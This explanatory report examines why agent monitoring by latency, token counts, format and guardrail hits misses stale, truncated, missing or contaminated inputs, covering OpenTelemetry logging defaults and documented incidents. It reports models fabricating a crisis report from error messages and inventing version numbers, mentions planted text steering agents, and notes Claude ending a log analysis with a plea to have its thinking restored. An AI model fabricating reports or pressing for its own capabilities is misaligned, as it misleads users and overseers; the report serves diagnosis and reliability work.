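# Why monitoring AI agents by output format, latency, token counts and guardrail hits misses errors in their reasoning inputs

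## What does an AI agent reason from, and how can those inputs be wrong?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on a task over several steps and takes actions along the way. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software, search records and process claims. Operators mostly check whether agents are working with methods developed for websites and databases. They record how long each answer took, whether an error occurred, how much text the model processed, whether the answer had the right format and whether an automatic filter was triggered. These measures don't describe the material the agent worked from, except for its length. An agent that reasons correctly from an out-of-date document can therefore give a wrong answer while all of these measures look normal.

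### Agents, tokens and context

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) settled on this definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to query a database, search the web or make a payment.

At each step of the loop, the software around the model sends it some text, and the model replies with either a final answer or a request to run a tool. If it asks for a tool, the software runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for another step. Steinder and Franke (2026) point out in *Towards an Agent Operating System* that nobody knows in advance how many steps a task will take, because the model decides at each one what to do next.

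The model keeps no memory of its own between steps. At step five, it has only what it learned in training, which cannot include yesterday's orders, and the text that the software sends it for that step, called the context. A reasoning input is any item in the context that the agent's conclusion depends on.

Engineers measure the context in tokens, the units a model breaks text into. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. Every model has a maximum context size, called its context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages.

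### How software assembles the context

An online shop might use an agent to decide refund requests. When a customer writes in, the software starts to build the text for the agent's first step. It puts the standing instructions at the top, covering what the agent is for, what it may approve and what form its answer must take. It also adds a description of each tool. Anthropic's *Context windows* counts all of this toward the context window, along with the earlier messages, the tool results and the answer the model is about to write.

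The conversation history comes next. Each customer message and agent reply stays in the text and goes back to the model at the next step, so the context grows with each message.

The shop's policies may be too long to include in full, so many agents use retrieval. Ahead of time, software splits the documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them. When a request arrives, it searches the index and places the best matches in the context. If someone edits a document, the index keeps the old version until the next rebuild. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an alternative in which the agent holds only file names or links and opens the live file when it needs it. This avoids "stale indexing" but is slower.

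Other facts, such as when the customer bought the item, aren't in any document. To get that date, the model calls the order tool, and the software runs the query and adds the result to the context. The model sees only that result, not the rest of the database. Many agents also save notes in files outside the context and read them back hours or weeks later. Each note contains whatever the agent had concluded when it wrote the note.

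All these items share limited space, so some text has to be removed as the total nears the limit. Chat programs may drop the oldest messages first. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a method that replaces the oldest tool results with placeholder text. In compaction, the model writes a summary that replaces the conversation. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, continues from such a summary and the five files it opened most recently. Each method relies on a guess about what later steps will need. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details "whose importance only becomes apparent later". *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how engineers run agents, notes that a sliding window, which keeps only the latest stretch of text, may discard early but important instructions.

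Trimming also makes a loss harder to see. If software sends more text than the window can hold, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error that an operator can hardly miss. Trimming prevents that error by removing some of the text first, so the request goes through.

Text can also drop out long before the window is full. Some agents hand part of the work to a helper agent, which, by Anthropic's figures, may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. Tools also commonly return long lists one page at a time.

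### A refund that should not have gone through

Until the end of October, the shop gave customers 30 days to ask for a refund. On 1 November, it cut the period to 14 days for all new requests, whatever the date of purchase. The software had last built the document index on 28 October.

On 5 November a customer asks for a refund on a purchase that is 20 days old. Retrieval finds the refund policy but places an outdated passage in the context, which allows refunds within 30 days. The order tool returns the correct purchase date. The agent calculates that the purchase is within the 30-day limit and approves the refund, although the shop's current rule forbids it.

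The answer is valid JSON, a standard layout of labelled fields that other software can read, and it took 1.8 seconds. The run triggered no guardrails, which are automatic filters that check prompts or answers against set rules. The model read 8,000 input tokens, which is between 4,800 and 6,400 words at Google's ratio and less than one per cent of a million-token window. The window had ample room for the new rule, but the rule was not in the index.

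In a variant of the case, the policy text is current and the purchase is recent enough to qualify, but the shop has already refunded the order. The order tool returns only the first page of results, without indicating that there is another, and the earlier refund is on the next page. The agent never sees that refund and pays the customer again.

### Four kinds of input fault

An input fault is a defect in an agent's reasoning inputs. It can take four forms, all of which can affect the refund agent.

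| Input fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | An item that the decision needed never reached the context. | A manager promised the customer a longer return period by email, and the agent has no access to email. |
| Truncated | An item was available, but software cut it, summarised it away or dropped it before the model read it. | The order tool passes on the first page of results and leaves out the page with the earlier refund. |
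| Stale | An item was once correct and no longer applies at the time of the decision. | The index still holds the 30-day rule on 5 November. |
| Contaminated | Error text, alerts or unlabelled material sits where the model expects evidence. | The order database times out, and its error message fills the field meant for the order history. |

Missing and truncated inputs look the same in the model's context, because the text is absent either way. An engineer can look for where the system dropped a truncated input, but a missing input may never have been in the system.

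*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) defines staleness by the period in which a document is valid. Its function g(t) equals 1 when the time of the question, t, falls within that period and 0 when it does not. A document can therefore become stale without any change to its text. On 31 October the shop's index was three days old and its refund rule was correct; a day later the rule was wrong, although nobody had changed the index. An old document can still be valid. One of the paper's examples is the *Chevron* doctrine in American law, under which judges deferred to federal agencies for four decades until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

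The scope of a rule matters as well as its dates. If the shop had applied the 14-day period only to purchases made from 1 November, the customer's purchase of 16 October would still fall under the old rule, and the agent's approval would be right. Someone has to know what the new rule covers, because a date on the document would not show that.

Attackers plant text in documents and web pages to steer agents, but contamination can also happen without an attacker. Contexts routinely contain text that didn't come from a user or a document. For some models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's interface inserts a notice after each tool call with the number of tokens left. That notice is harmless because it sits inside its own labelled tags. A similar message becomes a problem when it arrives unlabelled in place of a search result or a customer record.

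### Input faults and bad inferences

An agent can also reach a wrong answer by making a bad inference from sound inputs. Wang and colleagues describe a reimbursement agent that had the information it needed but classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity and paid for it.

A workable way to tell a bad inference from a bad input is to imagine a competent person who receives only the text that the model received. If that person would make the same mistake, the fault lies in the inputs; otherwise, the model made a bad inference. A careful clerk given the 30-day policy would also have approved the refund, so that error came from the inputs.

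The test divides failures differently from some published classifications. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts agent failures by where they appear in a run. Its reasoning category includes both "Insufficient Context", where essential information is missing from the model's input, and "Context Miss", where the agent overlooks information in its history. The clerk would fail only in the first case, so only "Insufficient Context" is an input fault. "Stale binding", a term used in *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), is also a bad inference despite its name, because the context contains both the old and the current value of something and the model answers with the old one.

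The repair depends on whether the agent made a bad inference or had bad inputs. A better model, clearer instructions or a second attempt may fix a bad inference, because the agent can still work out the right answer from the text it has. In the open models that Guo and colleagues examined, probes of the model's internal state could recover the updated value even when the model gave the outdated one. An intervention adjusted to each input corrected most of these errors when the question asked directly for the current value. No such intervention could have helped the refund agent, because its context didn't contain the 14-day rule. A stronger model would apply the 30-day rule more reliably, and running the agent five times would probably produce five approvals. The shop has to correct the inputs by rebuilding its index or making the order tool fetch every page.

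Which of the two problems is more common depends on the task. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) reports results for a memory system called Nous and separates questions where the relevant information never reached the context from those where it did but the model still answered wrongly. Among 841 questions that needed a single fact, the information was missing in 29 cases, and the model had it but answered wrongly in 129. Among 96 open-domain questions, missing information was the more common problem, with 35 cases against 21 wrong answers. A better model could therefore fix many of the single-fact errors, but it would not fix the open-domain errors caused by missing information, which were the majority.

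Some errors involve both bad input and bad reasoning, because an agent chooses part of its own input. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) asked agents to find all the products in a simulated store that met certain criteria. One agent fetched the first 100 products, found no match and stopped, although the store had more than 200 and the agent could have asked for the rest. A bad inference at an earlier step had left it with an incomplete list, on which it based its conclusion. Failing to request further results may be common. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) summarises a paper by Petrova, Mazniak and State, who found no case of an agent asking for a second chunk of results in production logs from software that serves four coding tools.

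### Monitoring and observability

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) defines monitoring as collecting and displaying quantitative data about a system in real time, such as counts of queries and errors. In practice, operators decide beforehand which measures matter and what range is normal, and an alarm goes off when a measure leaves that range. This suits failures that people have seen before or can foresee.

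According to O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, the engineer Rudolf Kálmán coined the term "observability" in control theory in 1960 to describe how well one can infer a system's internal states from its external outputs. In software, a system is observable if engineers can explain any state it gets into, including one they never predicted, without writing new code to investigate it. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains a widely used telemetry standard, describes observability as the ability to ask questions about a system from the outside. Some vendors treat "observability" and "monitoring" as synonyms, but *What Is Observability?* rejects that usage.

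A system can do well on monitoring and still fail its users. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but doesn't always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. Similarly, the refund agent's latency, token count, format and guardrail result were all normal on 5 November, so monitoring them would have shown a healthy system.

Suppose an accountant questions the payment a week later and an engineer has to explain it. The agent may have read the old policy, or it may have read the new one and misapplied it. If the shop kept only those four measures and the answer, both explanations fit the record, so the engineer cannot tell whether to rebuild the index or change the model. In Kálmán's sense, the system is not observable with respect to its inputs. To find out what happened, the engineer would need the policy passage that the model read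 on 5 November, or at least a note of its version. Wang and colleagues compared 17 tools for recording what agents do and judge that current observability for agents is "still largely designed for monitoring".

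## Which signals do operators log, and why are the inputs usually left out?

Whether an engineer can recover the policy passage that the refund agent read on 5 November depends on what the shop's software logged. An AI agent's log is usually a trace, which covers one request and consists of spans, one for each step, such as a search of the document index, a call to the model or a query to the order database. OpenTelemetry has been developing a vendor-neutral vocabulary for these spans since April 2024. It sets each field's name and whether software should fill it in by default, so it is a good guide to what operators get unless they change the settings.

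According to Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from a database company, OpenTelemetry's working group first set out to standardise fields describing the model call, such as the model's name, token counts and latency. It added a span for retrieval only in version 1.40, one version before the release current in May 2026. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, perhaps because of the model, a slow tool or a retry loop. Spans with durations and error codes work well for diagnosing that delay, but they are less useful for finding out why a quick answer was wrong.

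### Default and opt-in fields

The April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each field one of four requirement levels. Software must record required fields, and it must record conditionally required fields when their condition holds, such as the error type when a step fails. It should normally record recommended fields if their values are available, and opt-in fields only if the operator has switched them on. The table lists the main fields for three kinds of span.

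| Span | Required, always or under a condition | Recommended | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider, requested model, conversation identifier, error type | Responding model, finish reason, input and output tokens | Instructions, messages sent to the model, the model's answer, tool definitions |
| Retrieval | Operation, data source, error type | Server address | Search query, retrieved documents |
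| Tool call | Operation, error type | Tool name, type and description | Arguments, result |

The finish reason records why the model stopped, for instance because it completed its answer, reached a length limit or issued a tool call. The data source identifies the store that the agent searched.

Almost everything that could reveal an input fault is in the last column. By default, software that follows the conventions does not record instructions, inputs or outputs. It records the number of tokens the model read and the fact that a tool ran, but not the text the model read or what the tool returned.

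Even when an operator opts in to recording retrieved documents, the log may not show whether a document was current. OpenTelemetry recommends that each entry contain at least an identifier and a relevance score, which measures how well the document matched the search. One of its sample entries has only the identifier "doc_123" and the score 0.95. The recommendation doesn't include a date or a version, though operators can add them. In the refund case, the entry might be "refund-policy" with a score of 0.95 both on 31 October, when the policy was correct, and on 5 November, when it was not. The score would be high on both days because the passage is about what the customer asked.

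The conventions treat models differently. Greptime gives the example of a program that requests "gpt-4o" and receives an answer from "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", because a short model name can refer to several dated versions. OpenTelemetry therefore recommends recording the exact name of the model that responded. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also includes the agent's version when available. An engineer could learn which versions of the model and agent approved the refund, but not which version of the policy they applied.

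Opting in to recording the messages themselves would settle the question the accountant asks a week later. That field contains the conversation history as the software sent it to the model, normally including retrieved passages and tool results, so the engineer would find the 30-day rule there. However, OpenTelemetry allows logging software to filter or shorten the recorded messages, so if a passage is missing from the log, either the model never received it or the logging software cut it.

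### The refund in a default log

The trace below shows what the shop would log if it followed the conventions with default settings. The durations add up to the 1.8 seconds in the original example, and the input tokens for the two model calls total the same 8,000.

| Span | Duration | Other fields recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Agent run, "refund-agent" | 1.8 s | Agent version 1.0.0; 8,000 input tokens; 100 output tokens |
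| Retrieval from "shop-policies" | 0.1 s | No error |
| Model call | 0.7 s | Requested and responding model; 3,900 input tokens; 40 output tokens; finish reason "tool_calls" |
| Tool call, "get_order" | 0.2 s | No error |
| Model call | 0.8 s | Requested and responding model; 4,100 input tokens; 60 output tokens; finish reason "stop"; requested format JSON |

An engineer can tell from this trace that the agent searched the policies, then the model called a tool to look up the order, the tool returned something, and the model finished its answer normally. But the trace doesn't contain the customer's message, the 30-day passage or the purchase date. It doesn't even contain the decision to approve the refund, which the shop would have to look up in its payment records.

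In the variant where the shop pays twice, the trace would look much the same, because the order tool's span would again show a name, a short duration and no error. If the shop had opted in to recording tool results, the log would contain the first page of results, but nothing in it would show that there was a second page.

The April 2026 OpenTelemetry conventions list operations such as model calls, retrieval and tool execution, but no guardrail check, so vendors add their own spans for guardrails. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) shows a trace from the company's product with guardrail spans beside the model calls. OpenTelemetry also defines a place to attach a quality score to an answer, but Wang stresses that another program has to produce the score.

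### Changes since April 2026

In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions into a separate repository so that they could change independently of the rest of the standard. The project no longer maintains the earlier page, according to *Moved*, the notice at the old address. Wang reports that the conventions still had "Development" status on 21 August 2026 and that the new repository had no official release.

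According to Wang's description of the new repository, the scope has grown to include spans for planning and for memory operations, which matter for agents that keep notes. The event that carries full prompts and answers is still opt-in.

OpenTelemetry doesn't appear to have a field for the date or version of a retrieved document. Its old field list, *Gen AI*, gives only an identifier and a score as the recommended minimum for a retrieved document, and Wang mentions no date or version field in the new repository. The project may have added one anyway, since the old list probably stopped changing at the move and Wang doesn't list every field. Even so, it would help only operators whose document stores keep that information and whose software passes it on.

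### How closely practice follows the defaults

Many products can record much more than they do by default. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026), a company paper on agent reliability, distinguishes two groups of tools. General monitoring products such as Datadog and Prometheus track processor use, memory, latency and call success rates. Platforms built for language models, such as LangSmith, Arize Phoenix and Langfuse, log prompts, responses and tool calls, and LangSmith can store the full input and output of every model call.

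The groups have started to overlap. Datadog now accepts OpenTelemetry's generative AI spans, and its description of the feature lists the model, tokens, latency, cost, finish reason and details of tool and agent operations. Traceloop's *GenAI Semantic Conventions* describes a logging library with additional fields for prompts and completions. Operators can therefore log the inputs with existing software.

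It is less clear how many operators record inputs. Greptime writes that most teams end up storing content outside the trace and keeping a link to it, which would mean that most teams do record their inputs somewhere. It gives no figures, and it names its own database as a possible place for the content. It is therefore safer to say that inputs are left out by default than that most operators leave them out. Defaults matter because they are the easiest to set up. In Greptime's Python example, a single line of code produces spans for every call to an OpenAI model, but recording the text requires a separate setting.

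Recording the text also doesn't mean that anyone reads it. Liu points out that staff can't check logs one by one in a system with tens of thousands of interactions a day. Most stored prompts are evidence for a later investigation and don't raise an alarm.

### Privacy, cost and access

OpenTelemetry gives three reasons for leaving content out by default: storage can be expensive, regulations may restrict what an operator keeps, and operational data and user data may need different access rules.

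Logging the refund agent's context raises privacy concerns because it may contain the customer's name, address and past orders, along with whatever the customer wrote about why the product was unsuitable. Copying all this into a trace creates a second store of personal data, often in a system run by an outside vendor. Greptime notes that anyone with access to the traces can then read it, including engineers who only need to find out why a tool is slow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation adds a legal reason to log less, because it requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it.

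The privacy argument is much stronger for some inputs than for others. A shop's refund policy and its version number contain no personal data. OpenTelemetry warns that messages, search queries, and tool arguments and results may contain sensitive information. It gives no such warning for the list of retrieved documents, but still makes that list opt-in. An operator who accepts the default to protect privacy therefore also loses document identifiers, which would often be harmless to keep.

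Storage costs rise quickly with agents because each model call normally resends the earlier context. If a run makes 20 model calls, starting with a context of 5,000 tokens and adding 2,000 at each call, the last context is 43,000 tokens long, but all 20 total 480,000 tokens, about 11 times as much. At roughly four characters per token, that is nearly two megabytes for one run and about 19 gigabytes for 10,000 runs. The default fields for the same run might take up a few dozen kilobytes. Most of the difference is repetition, so a system that stored each item once and referred to it afterwards would need far less space.

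Inputs can also be too large to log easily. OpenTelemetry warns that messages may exceed the size limits monitoring products set for a single field or entry. For the same reason, it recommends against recording full tool definitions by default, although a changed tool description can alter what an agent does.

### Storing content elsewhere

OpenTelemetry recommends that production systems with large volumes or sensitive data store the content separately and put only a reference in the span. Engineers can then look at durations and errors without seeing customer messages, and a smaller group can open the content to investigate a complaint. The operator can also delete the content sooner than the rest of the trace.

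The conventions describe one way to do this. Just before the logging software writes the messages to the trace, it passes them to code that the operator supplies, which uploads them and records their location. Logging software should run this code even for requests whose traces it won't keep, because many operators save only a sample of their traces to reduce costs. If the code ran only for the saved traces, an operator that kept one trace in a hundred would have a one per cent chance of having the inputs to any particular disputed refund.

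The April 2026 text does not yet define a common way to record references to externally stored content, which it marks as a "TODO", so each operator or vendor has to invent its own. A reference is also useful only if it leads to the content the agent received. If the shop saved a link to its live policy page instead of a copy of the passage, an engineer who followed the link a week later would find the 14-day rule and might conclude that the agent had misread it.

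### What practitioners told NIST

The same difficulties appear in a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants in total, and on 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring:

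- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors, including transparency and the quality of outputs
- security against attacks and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people

None of the six categories specifically covers the material a system reasons from. A stale policy would fit best under functionality, since the refund agent no longer does what the shop intends. The default trace is mostly useful for operations.

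Participants had trouble deciding what to measure. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get instead of where the answer is likely to be. Operators show this tendency when they watch latency and token counts because the logging software supplies them automatically. Rao and colleagues also list the scattering of logs across distributed infrastructure as a barrier to operational monitoring. Records of an agent's inputs are especially likely to be scattered, because the document index, the order database and the model may each have a separate log.

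Participants wanted to know how to review system logs without compromising users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that an organisation can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. They also cite a finding that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help outsiders identify its users. Leaving prompt text out of a trace therefore reduces the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

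The workshop quotations are anonymous and come from notes, so they show which problems practitioners recognise but not how common each is. They also date from spring 2025, before OpenTelemetry had a standard span for retrieval.

### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used in hiring, credit scoring or decisions on public benefits. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market and to oversight by the organisation using it. Both must keep any logs they control for at least six months.

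Article 12 explicitly requires high-risk systems to log input data only when they are used for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

For other high-risk systems, the duty depends on how one reads "events relevant for" identifying risks. An agent that decides benefit claims under a repealed regulation creates a risk, and a log without the regulation's text or version would do little to expose it. A regulator could therefore argue that the version belongs in the log, though a provider could reply that the article names input data where it must be recorded. Article 26 doesn't resolve this, because it requires user organisations to ensure that input data under their control is relevant and sufficiently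 representative but doesn't say that they must log it.

As adopted, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses in the Act's list, so operators should check the current legal text for the date that applies to them. These duties are unlikely to apply to the shop's refund agent, because the list doesn't include refunds for online purchases.

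## What happened in documented cases where an agent's inputs failed?

The refund agent is an invented example, but three published accounts from 2026 describe real systems whose inputs failed. A software bug caused Anthropic's coding agent to lose its earlier reasoning. An Amazon engineer acted on advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. An independent researcher documented 22 personal-assistant failures that lasted for hours or weeks without setting off a useful alarm.

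### How Claude Code lost its reasoning

The model in Claude Code writes out its reasoning as it decides which files to edit and which commands to run. The software normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see at later steps why it made earlier changes. Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes how an attempt to save time and money removed most of this reasoning from the history.

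The change concerned prompt caching. Anthropic's servers store text they have recently processed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that the servers fully process only what has changed, and that Anthropic charges a lower rate for re-reading the stored text. The servers delete this text after a period of inactivity, so they have to process the whole history again when the user sends another message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user with 900,000 tokens in the context returns after an hour and can use a significant share of a usage limit on one message.

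On 26 March 2026 Anthropic released a change to make resuming an idle Claude Code session cheaper and faster. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code would have the servers drop the old reasoning, leaving less text to process. After that, it was supposed to go back to sending the full reasoning.

Instead, the instruction to drop old reasoning stayed on for the rest of the session, so with every later request the servers kept only the most recent block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the software treated it as a new turn, and even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. The agent kept going with less and less record of why it was acting as it was. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices.

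This truncated input caused no error message because the request was valid. Keeping only the latest turn's reasoning is a documented option, and an earlier version of Anthropic's guide to context editing lists it as the default.

The clearing was also hard to see from outside. It happens on Anthropic's servers, while the program that sends the request keeps its own history unchanged, so that history doesn't show what the model read. According to the reference for Anthropic's Ruby library, the servers' reply can include the number of reasoning turns and tokens cleared. In an affected session, these counts should have shown clearing on turn after turn. The postmortem doesn't mention whether anyone was watching them.

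### Why the tests passed and staff couldn't reproduce the bug

The change passed several human and automated code reviews. It also passed unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and end-to-end tests, which run the product as a whole. Automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff didn't expose the bug either.

One reason is that the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Anthropic calls this a corner case, but some customers regularly used such sessions. Willison (2026), a developer, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones.

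Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One changed how messages queued on the server and applied only to staff. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It released the fix on 10 April, 15 days after the faulty change.

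Users were the first to notice the problems with Claude Code. Anthropic began investigating their complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback, and neither its staff's own use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. It credits the customers who sent reports through the product's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online. Fortune (2026) reported that several customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

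The bug probably did raise costs, which operators commonly measure. The cache covers the history only up to the first change, so removing a block of reasoning made the servers process everything after it again. Anthropic believes these cache misses explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. An engineer who investigated the rising cost might have found the bug, but the cost alone wouldn't have shown that the agent was working without its earlier reasoning.

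After finding the cause, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic now lets the reviewer read additional repositories, which suggests that the original review may also have had too little context.

### Two other changes in the same weeks

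The postmortem covers three changes that affected different users at different times. Only the clearing bug was an input fault.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | It received the same text but reasoned less about it. |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | It no longer received most of its earlier reasoning. |
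| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | It received one more instruction, complete and as intended. |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users could raise the effort again, but most kept the default, and many complained that the agent had become less capable.

The third change was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal testing found no problem. Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The instruction was poor, but none of the model's inputs were missing or out of date.

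Given the dates, the clearing bug cannot have caused a complaint from 10 March, but a complaint from 1 April could be about the lower effort, the lost reasoning or both. To Anthropic, the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

### An outside analysis of 6,852 sessions

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate these causes. It analyzes one user's logs, covering 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ attributes the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, who published it on GitHub.

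The agent read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. These are plausible signs of an agent that has lost track of its work, and InfoQ considers the symptoms a close match for the causes in Anthropic's postmortem.

However, the timing doesn't fit the clearing bug well. The data end on 1 April, so they overlap with the bug for only a week. The number of files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week, more than a month before Anthropic released the faulty change. It was 1.7 in the week of 16 March, then 2.0 and 1.6 in the last two weeks of data. These figures don't indicate a further decline when the bug arrived.

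The user also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and ten or more in early March, across ten projects. Most of the January logs were missing, so the baseline is short. Claude wrote the analysis from the logs and ended it with a plea to have its ability to think restored.

The user wrote a script that caught phrases such as "should I continue?" and forced the agent to keep working. It fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. That difference may mean little, because the user added each phrase after a specific incident, and the script may simply not have existed before that date.

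The analysis links the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from users. Cherny, posting as bcherny, replied that the change affected only the display. He pointed to the lower default effort and to adaptive thinking, introduced on 9 February, which lets the model decide how long to reason. After reading transcripts from another user, he found that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented details such as a version number. He suspected adaptive thinking, but the postmortem doesn't list it as a cause. The session files are therefore good evidence that this user's agent began to behave differently in February, but weak evidence about the effects of the clearing bug.

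### Amazon and the outdated wiki

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had a series of outages. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites a *Financial Times* report of four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices.

Amazon disputed the newspaper's coverage in a public statement. It said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice" that the tool "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". In the wording Roytburg quotes, the tool is "an agent".

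By this account, the tool drew on an old wiki page, the engineer acted on its advice, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and describes it as a user error. It has a point, since an engineer who read the same page without an AI tool might have made the same mistake. But a wiki page often shows when it was last edited, and a tool's advice may not include that date.

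The press reports give AI a larger role. Rogelberg (2026), also citing the *Financial Times*, writes that some of the outages resulted from AI coding features. According to Roytburg, the newspaper saw two versions of a document Amazon prepared for a meeting about the outages. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of the previous year, and the second left this out. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, acknowledged that Amazon hadn't fully established safeguards for using generative AI. NDTV links one outage to Q, Amazon's coding assistant.

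Amazon tightened reviews and required more documentation for changes to about 335 critical systems, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Amazon denies reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need senior approval for every AI-assisted change.

The harm from the outdated page is unknown. Canadian Occupational Safety cites reported losses of 120,000 orders in an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March, but neither Amazon nor the press accounts identify which outage involved the wiki. The wiki detail also comes only from Amazon, which had an interest in playing down the role of AI. Amazon doesn't describe the page or the advice, so the tool may have misread a page that was only partly out of date.

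None of these accounts describes how Amazon monitored the tool, which checks passed, who realised the advice was wrong or how long that took. The case therefore supports only the claim that a stale input contributed to a real incident, not that checks on latency, token counts or guardrails missed anything.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

The third account has far more detail about monitoring. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a personal assistant that had run continuously on one Mac since early March. It used models from eight providers, carried out about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its user through WhatsApp and Discord. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks on its configuration and behaviour.

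Wu documented 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. In each, every automated indicator stayed normal for a period while the system was failing or had already failed. This pattern is related to what cloud engineers call gray failure. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1 | A messaging app folded long messages at an undocumented length. |
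| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, all wrong, and ran without its filter for five days. |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | A used-up free quota reached the user only as "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". |
| Fabrication from polluted context | 4 | A model turned error messages into a report on an industry crisis. |
| Omitted steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. |

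Many of these cases are ordinary software faults that would have occurred without a language model. The clearest input faults are three of the four fabrications, in which a model read contaminated text and then wrote something false. In the fourth, the model call failed and a simple script sent leftover headings as if they were a finished review.

The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent had saved a note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md saying that a task was complete. The surrounding software reserved that name for a control file, and any text in it triggered an instruction to reply with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. The software then removed the acknowledgement from outgoing messages, so the user got no replies even though each part was working as designed.

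### The "platform crisis"

Every night, one of the assistant's jobs looked for themes across about 290 notes. It first asked a model to pick out important signals from the notes, then asked a model to combine those signals into a report. One night the job went wrong as follows:

1. A note contained a malformed character from a web page.
2. The character made the program fail while it was writing a request to the model, so it sent only part of the request.
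3. The software that passed requests to the model rejected the incomplete one with the error "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
4. A logging function printed this error to the channel that the job used for results, instead of the separate channel for errors.
5. The job saved the error messages as though they were signals from the notes.
6. The second model call received these messages with an instruction to find themes. The model wrote a confident analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
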